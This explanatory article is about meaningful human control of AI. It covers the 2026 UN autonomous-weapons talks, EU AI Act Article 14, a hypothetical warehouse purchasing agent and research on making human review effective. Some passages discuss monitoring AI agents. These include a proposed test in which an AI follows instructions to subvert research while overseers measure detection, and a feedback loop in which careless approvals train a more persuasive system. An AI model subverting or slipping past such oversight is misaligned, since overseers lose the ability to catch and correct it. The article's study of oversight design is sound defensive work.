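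In August 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) supported a later draft that also required such weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The experts adopted their final report on 4 September, after American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising it on the last day. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post investigation, reports that the two delegations removed the requirements for predictability and reliability, as well as a provision for people to review targets identified by AI before an attack. According to Human Rights Watch, the references to explainability and traceability were also removed.

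The report still treats human control and judgement as necessary for complying with international law, but the deleted passages described much of what a person would need to have that control. An officer who can't predict what a weapon will do, or find out why it chose a target, is poorly placed to meet the tracing condition. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, had made a similar point in March in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), which called users' working understanding of a system a key part of meaningful human control.

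Even the words that remained in the report are open to different readings. According to a United Nations transcript of the final session, Türkiye accepted the report on the understanding that "control" and "human judgment" create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control. It also took the text to permit autonomous functions within limits authorised beforehand by a person.

Automated Decision Research, which monitors states' positions, counts 76 states that were ready to negotiate from the experts' draft as it stood before the final changes (*Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). Seventy of them belong to the convention and make up a majority of its members, but that wasn't enough to start negotiations when the members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do next. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*,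 describes how the proposal changed from a binding treaty to an instrument of uncertain legal status. At about 3:30 on the last morning, after objections from Russia, "elaborate" replaced "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions was removed. Løvold works for an advocacy group that wanted a treaty, but the conference president, Julien Thöni, confirmed the change of verb in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

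ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the members now have until 2028 to work out a possible agreement, without a commitment to binding rules. The Swiss foreign ministry welcomed this as a significant step, in a statement reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). President Trump also ordered an update to the United States' own directive in June, but IANS reports that the government hadn't released it by late September.

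### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act contains the most detailed legal duty of human oversight for civilian AI systems, though it doesn't cover military ones. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, to a degree that suits the risk, the context and the system's autonomy.

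The people in charge must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it behaves strangely and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to ignore or reverse its output, stop the system and remain aware of automation bias, which the law mentions by name. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

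Most of these systems don't need an approval gate, and it may be enough that a person can override or stop them. The rule is stricter for systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

The reference to automation bias is welcome but modest, because being aware of the bias doesn't remove it, as Skitka's experiments showed. The UN draft of December 2025 went further, calling on states to prevent and reduce automation bias as far as possible. Mitchell and colleagues object more broadly that such rules list what overseers must be able to do but contain little about whether anyone could realistically do it at each decision.

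Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as machinery and medical devices. An orchestrator that buys pump seals probably wouldn't count as high-risk, so the spare-parts company could choose its own form of oversight.

### Three ways to run the warehouse

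Suppose the company's directors want stock-outs under 2%, but would accept a few more stock-outs to avoid buying over 40% of their seals from one supplier. Tracking requires the purchases to respond to each supplier's share. Tracing requires someone who understands how the orchestrator buys and knows that they are answerable for the results.

Both conditions can hold with daily approval. If the plan shows each supplier's share and the manager knows the warehouse, the manager can refuse an order that would take a supplier past 40%. But if the screen shows only quantities and prices, the manager might approve a series of sensible orders that leave the second supplier providing 70% of the seals by October. Tracking would then have failed, even though the manager read every plan carefully and agrees with the directors.

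Tracing may fail as well. The directors may assume that the manager is watching the shares, while the manager assumes that the software enforces a limit and the developer doesn't know about any limit. Each extra AI service adds another place where such a gap can occur. Mitchell and colleagues note that systems under an orchestrator can fail because one agent doesn't pass on information that another needs. For example, the forecasting service might mark a forecast as doubtful, and the orchestrator might leave the warning out of the plan. The manager would then approve the order without knowing that the forecast was doubtful.

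A gate can also stop the company from acting on a good reason. If the manager is ill for three days and a hospital urgently needs a seal that is on the shelf, the orchestrator can't add the shipment to its plan, even though everyone at the company would want the seal sent. Tracking covers what a system fails to do as well as what it does, so the gate makes control worse in this case.

A veto window solves that problem. If each plan takes effect at noon unless the manager objects, the hospital gets its seal. But suppose the orchestrator proposes a plan every morning that the manager would refuse if they read it, and the manager misses one morning in five at random. The chance that the plan takes effect within five working days is

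$$1-0.8^5\approx 0.67$$

Under an approval gate, an unread plan would wait. A veto also makes it harder to trace responsibility, because the company can't fairly blame a manager for failing to object while on a plane. Responsibility for plans that go ahead unread should fall on whoever chose the noon deadline and decided that nobody needed to cover for the manager.

In the third arrangement, nobody approves plans. Each January, a director who used to run the warehouse sets the 2% target, a budget and the 40% limit. Separate software checks every order against them, and the orchestrator can't change them. A member of staff compares the purchases with the limits each month, and anyone in the warehouse can stop the system. When the second supplier reaches 40%, the software blocks further orders from it, even if stock-outs rise. The purchases respond to the directors' reason, and the director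 understands the system and accepts responsibility for it. Both conditions can therefore hold even though no person has approved any of the 250 plans.

These limits closely resemble the measures in the UN draft of December 2025. Türkiye's reading of the final report would allow a similar arrangement for weapons. The provision on reviewing AI-identified targets, which the United States and Russia removed, would have required something closer to daily approval.

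The annual arrangement is weakest when a reason to change the orders arises that nobody foresaw in January. If a newspaper reports in May that the second supplier has been dumping waste in a river, the orders will continue within the 40% limit until someone changes the instructions. A manager reviewing the next morning's plan might have refused it. The director therefore keeps meaningful control only by following events and being ready to change the goal during the year.

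Meaningful human control is also compatible with system-level agency. Given the annual goal, the composite might pass several tests of agency because it keeps finding ways around obstacles to its 2% target. People could still control it in the tracking and tracing sense, much as a company can control a determined salesperson who plans each week alone.

### Too vague to enforce?

The law professor Rebecca Crootof, in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016), observed that the term had won wide support without an agreed definition. Governments that want very different rules can all endorse it. She worried that some interpretations might weaken existing protections, and argued that the law of war should be the minimum. An inspector would struggle to apply the term, since it doesn't specify whether 20 seconds is long enough to approve a target, or what the officer has to read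 in that time.

Supporters reply that law has many open standards. Courts apply "reasonable care" without a complete definition and make it more precise case by case. Article 36 also meant the term "meaningful human control" to start a discussion about what control requires, and saw its openness as an advantage. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the ICRC still says that states must act to preserve meaningful human control.

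This reply is much stronger for civilian AI than for weapons. Regulators and courts will be able to interpret Article 14 in real cases, with evidence about what the overseer saw and did. If each army decides for itself what counts as control, as Russia prefers, outsiders might never examine the cases that would give the term its meaning.

The two conditions are also easier to check than the phrase. An auditor could give the warehouse system test data in which one supplier has 45% of the seals, and see whether it keeps ordering from that supplier. The auditor could then ask the responsible director to predict what the system will do in several situations, and compare the predictions with what it does. Neither test would settle the moral and political question of which reasons ought to count.

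### Blaming the nearest person

Another criticism is that human control can protect a company better than it protects the public. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame when a system they had little control over fails. The operator protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

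One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open but an indicator light led the operators to think it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close. Much of the blame nevertheless fell on the operators.

A similar division of blame followed the death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but not the company. The driver had been looking away from the road, but federal investigators also found that Uber had supervised its safety drivers poorly and had done little to counter the complacency that comes from watching a machine that usually works.

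Defenders of meaningful human control can reply that the tracing condition forbids holding operators responsible for what they couldn't have understood or changed. Either someone else is responsible, or the system wasn't under control at all. *Meaningful Human Control* (Cavalcante Siebert et al., 2022) makes it a design requirement that a person's responsibility match their ability and authority to control the system.

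That answers the criticism of the doctrine, but companies can still use its language without meeting its conditions. If the second supplier goes bankrupt in October, the warehouse log will contain about 200 approvals with the manager's name on them, but not the name of the person who left the suppliers' shares off the screen.

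## Which designs make review effective?

If the screen had shown each supplier's share, the manager would have had a fact that was missing from all 200 approvals. But that wouldn't help a manager with a hundred other plans to read, or one whose bonus depends on low stock-outs. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) names four conditions, all of which a person must meet for their oversight to work.

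The reviewer needs causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives them only a "pseudo-option". They also need epistemic access, which means knowing enough to see a risk and what would reduce it. A doctor with 1.2 seconds to review an insurance claim may have the power to refuse it, but has no time to learn why they should. The reviewer needs self-control to choose an action and carry it through, which exhaustion or a very dull job can prevent. Finally, they need fitting intentions, which means wanting to do the job properly.

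Sterz and colleagues define effective oversight by how well it reduces risk. To give the warehouse direction as well, the manager needs to know about trends and rejected alternatives, and to have some power over the goal. Refusing should also take no more effort than approving, so the company could ask for a one-sentence explanation of every approval or refusal.

### Fewer gates, with more to decide at each

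People seem to engage more with plans than with single actions, since Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. Turan's simulation suggests that sending every request to a tired reviewer can increase the number of dangerous actions that get through.

How much review a company needs depends partly on which system it uses. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a 76% reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. For 250 warehouse plans, that would mean reviewing 98 plans with the first system and 74 with the second. A company choosing an orchestrator should therefore compare how much review each one needs as well as how accurate each one is.

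Mitchell and colleagues also recommend batch review, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then shows all the changes together. A reviewer looking at a month's orders grouped by supplier could see a gradual shift towards one of them, which is easy to miss in a list sorted by date. But batches also make it easy to approve many decisions with one careless click, as the former Cigna doctor did with 50 denials at a time.

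A review gate can offer more than approval or refusal. OpenAI designed Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, to ask for confirmation before consequential actions, require active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and decline some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand control back to a person, who can change the details or add context before the work continues. These options let the manager correct a plan without starting again, but they don't ensure that the manager thinks about the plan.

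### Thinking before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing functions are design features that make people think before they accept an AI system's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested three of them in an online experiment with 199 participants. People looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to click to see them, wait 30 seconds for them, or make their own choice first.

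| Participants who chose the right ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion with explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled people's success when the AI was wrong, but they still did much worse than people with no AI. The averages imply that success fell slightly when the AI was right, from about 72% to 67%. Forcing made no real difference overall, so a company that only wanted more correct answers would have gained nothing from it. But people followed 48% of the wrong suggestions with forcing, compared with 64% without it, and that drop matters more to a company that wants the manager's own judgement to affect purchases.

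When the AI was wrong, people did best with the forcing designs, which they liked and trusted least. On average, they preferred these designs only slightly less than plain explanations, and the difference could have been chance. But people who enjoy demanding mental work clearly preferred the plain explanations, even though they gained the most from forcing. If a company let its reviewers choose, those who benefit most from forcing might therefore go without it.

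Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on AI plans in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They gave 214 people writing tasks, each with an AI plan and a draft based on it, and planted an error in three of the five plans. Some participants answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some considered what would happen if an important step changed, some did both and some did neither.

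According to the abstract, questions about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance", but the results are less clear. People who answered those questions accepted fewer flawed plans than people who considered changes, but the difference from people who answered no questions wasn't statistically significant. When the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumption questions were associated with 55% lower odds of accurate feedback than no questions. The study therefore gives little reason to add such questions to the warehouse's review step.

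Having the manager write down a view before opening the plan is more promising, though Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between their three kinds of cognitive forcing. The written view also gives the company a record of what the manager wanted, which it can later compare with what it bought.

### Planting a bad plan

Reviewers may have little idea how well they are doing. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied checks didn't detect. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

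Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, although some of the extra time probably went on the repair. After the first three tasks, participants saw their results, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain part of the rise, because there was no comparison group that didn't see its results.

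Obvious failures made people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The samples are small, but reviewers may need regular feedback to stay alert.

Many airports already give their baggage screeners such feedback. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a real bag and records whether the screener notices it. Under EU regulation, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum score must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found an average detection rate of 88% at the airport they studied. Anthropic's testers refused only 14% of the dangerous commands planted in their sessions, but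 trained screeners looking for weapons have a narrower task.

The 88% may overstate how well screeners would find real weapons. When 51 screeners rated 600 of these images, they judged that 34% had a visual fault or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners could learn to look for these signs of a fake. If the warehouse's planted plans all ordered 3,000 seals instead of 300, the manager would likewise learn to check quantities and little else.

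*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), which proposes a way to check AI judgement in science, recommends establishing the right answer independently, keeping a verified copy and introducing one known error into another copy. The warehouse could do the same with its plans, and count a flawed plan as caught only if the manager identifies the error. Its software would have to stop the flawed plan from taking effect even if the manager approved it.

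Suppose a colleague plants 24 bad plans over a year among 250 real ones, of which five are bad. The share of bad plans the manager sees rises from 2% to about 11%. That increase may itself improve detection, because screeners miss a larger share of threats when threats are rare. A manager who catches 80% of bad plans would usually catch between 15 and 23 of the 24, so the number caught is too imprecise to reveal a small decline. But it would easily distinguish that manager from one who performs like Anthropic's testers and catches about three.

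Planted mistakes mostly test whether review prevents accidents. To test whether the manager controls the system's direction, the company could run a simulation in which the orchestrator gradually moves purchases to one supplier through orders that each seem reasonable, and see when the manager objects. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a related test for AI developers, in which an AI system follows instructions to subvert their research and they measure how often their oversight detects it. The paper rates the test's feasibility as low to moderate because it needs a realistic copy of the working environment, though a warehouse would be easier to copy than a research laboratory.

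### Who reviews, and when permission ends

A manager judged on stock-outs has a conflict of interest when reviewing plans. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict for someone who must recruit the best candidates and also check the recruitment system for unfairness. Mitchell and colleagues recommend giving the review to someone who doesn't benefit from approval. This should remove one motive for approving, but the new reviewer may know less about the warehouse. Adding a second reviewer may not help, since the students in Skitka's study did no better in pairs than alone.

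Mitchell and colleagues also suggest rotating people between tasks, or between doing a task with AI and without it. The warehouse manager could draft one plan a month without the orchestrator, which should help maintain the skills needed to judge its plans. Changing the reviewer every week would give reviewers rest and bring a fresh view, but each person would see only part of a gradual shift between suppliers.

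A manager who spends all day clicking "approve" has neither stimulating work nor autonomy. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), based on design workshops, argues that both can support the conditions set out by Sterz and colleagues.

Plans and budgets can also expire. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) distinguishes an agent's memory and its record of unfinished tasks from lasting authority to act. An orchestrator could therefore remember last year's late deliveries while its permission to spend money ends every Friday. Expiry matters because old permissions tend to accumulate, as when users of coding agents click "don't ask again".

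Suppose the orchestrator may spend $20,000 a week. If the person responsible leaves and nobody notices, a budget that expires weekly limits new spending to $20,000, while one approved for the whole year could allow over $1 million. But an urgent order may arrive after the weekly budget expires, so the company might keep a small emergency allowance. People may also start renewing permissions without reviewing them. To prevent this, a director renewing the 2% target should have to enter a number and a reason in an empty form, rather than click to approve last quarter's number.

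Zhu and Cai recommend giving agents wider powers only where there is evidence that people can detect failures, recover from them and keep control. They present this as a guiding principle, not a tested result. The case for expiring budgets also depends more on reasoning than on experiments.

### Which proposals have evidence behind them?

Mitchell and colleagues' list is the broadest collection of these designs. It has six categories, and the evidence for them is uneven.

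| Category | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Friction before approval | Recording a view before seeing the plan | Helped people resist wrong suggestions; the result for plans is unclear |
| Choosing what needs approval | Batch review | Indirect, from how often people reject plans and prompts |
| Monitoring the reviewer | Planted errors, review times | Regular use at airports; shorter reviews went with missed defects |
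| Training and practice | Lessons on automation bias, work without AI | Lessons reduced one kind of error among Skitka's students |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotation | Mostly research on fatigue |
| Role design | Separating the reviewer from the beneficiary | Mostly argument |

Mitchell and colleagues ran no tests of their own, and they describe two monitoring methods as new proposals. One tracks whether reviewers ask for more information as the stakes rise. The other tracks whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewer tires, which could reveal the feedback loop in which careless approvals train a more persuasive system. They also warn that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure. For example, a manager with a minimum reading time could leave the plan open without reading it.

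Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections to their proposals. One is that people will adapt to AI agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions, and that agents are changing faster than research on their users. The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues partly supports both sides. People improved after seeing their results, but those with more experience of AI agents were no better at fixing hidden defects. Adaptation therefore seems to need feedback, which ordinary use often doesn't provide.

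Another objection is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these are necessary, but note that people may not read them and that no screen can make up for an exhausting job or an unqualified reviewer. The last objection is that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this assumes future advances, and that flexible systems will still fail when users want conflicting things.

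### When does an AI critic replace the reviewer?

An AI critic could show the manager that Tuesday's plan relies on a doubtful forecast or that a cheaper plan exists. In *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, Xu and Chen (2026) had an AI model from a second provider review a coding agent's work. The reviewer made an important finding in eight of 20 rounds. With so few rounds, the true rate could plausibly be from 19% to 64%.

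Their software had also accepted reviews of incomplete input as complete. They later found that it counted a review as finished even when the reviewing program had ended with an error. So if a critic reports no problems, the manager also needs to know that the critic received the whole plan.

*A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) describes nine software features that its authors built with an AI reviewer at each gate. They counted the reviewer's findings but didn't confirm that each was a real defect, and they had no comparison without the gates, so the study can't establish how many mistakes the gated reviews prevented.

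Critics may also work better on familiar problems than on new ones. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) reports that people noticed about 70% of the incidents in a working AI agent system by looking at what its users saw. The researchers then built an automated observer to check daily for patterns from past incidents. It caught none of the four incidents they had held back to test it on new problems. Four incidents is a very small sample, but the result suggests having software check for known problems so that people have more time to look for new ones.

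A critic helps the manager by supplying facts or objections for the manager to weigh. If the critic's verdict decides the outcome, it has replaced the manager. A critic that approves 200 of the 250 plans by itself has replaced the manager for those 200, and may have done so for the other 50 if the manager simply repeats its advice.

In work that Sterz and colleagues cite, software proposed a set of answers that very probably included the right one. If the set had more than one answer, a person chose among them. This led to better decisions on certain tasks. But the method works best when there is a right answer, and a choice between lower costs and less dependence on a supplier may not have one. If the critic removes every plan that costs more, that choice is settled before a person reviews the plans.

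The company could test whether the critic's verdict is replacing the manager's judgment by occasionally hiding the verdict while still showing the critic's facts. If the manager then made very different decisions about similar plans, the verdict would be strongly influencing the manager's usual decisions. The manager could also record an opinion of each plan before seeing the critic's advice. Software that enforces a 40% limit on any supplier's share raises less concern, because a person chose the limit.

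People may notice when they no longer have a real choice. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment on overseeing drones in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to a crash than participants who had a choice. The paper also notes that this may matter less if oversight is meant only to improve performance. It matters a great deal if the manager is meant to set the direction.

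### What would this cost the warehouse?

Some useful changes would take the manager almost no extra time. The screen could show each supplier's share over the past year and the best plan the orchestrator dropped. Software could check each order against the approved plan and the 40% limit. The measures with the best evidence, recording a view first, planting errors and giving feedback, take more time. Renewing the target every quarter has less evidence behind it, but it takes little enough time to be worth adding.

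| Work over a year | Time |
|---|---|
| Manager reads 250 plans for 30 minutes each | 125 hours |
| Manager spends 5 minutes recording a view before each plan | 21 hours |
| Colleague spends an hour preparing each of 24 planted plans | 24 hours |
| Manager reads the planted plans | 12 hours |
| Manager reviews results and missed errors for an hour a month | 12 hours |
| Director spends 2 hours each quarter renewing or changing the target | 8 hours |

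With these assumed times, the total is about 202 hours, compared with 125 for reading the plans alone. For an organisation that buys millions of dollars' worth of parts, 77 hours is a modest amount of extra work. A small warehouse might plant fewer errors or have the manager record a view only when a plan changes supplier.

The company could also replan every second day. The whole programme would then take about 129 hours a year for 125 real plans, almost the same as reading 250 plans without it. The next plan would come an average of one day after a new shortage, instead of half a day. If the company wanted a new plan every 15 minutes, each plan would need 35 minutes of a manager's time, so at least three people would have to do nothing else.
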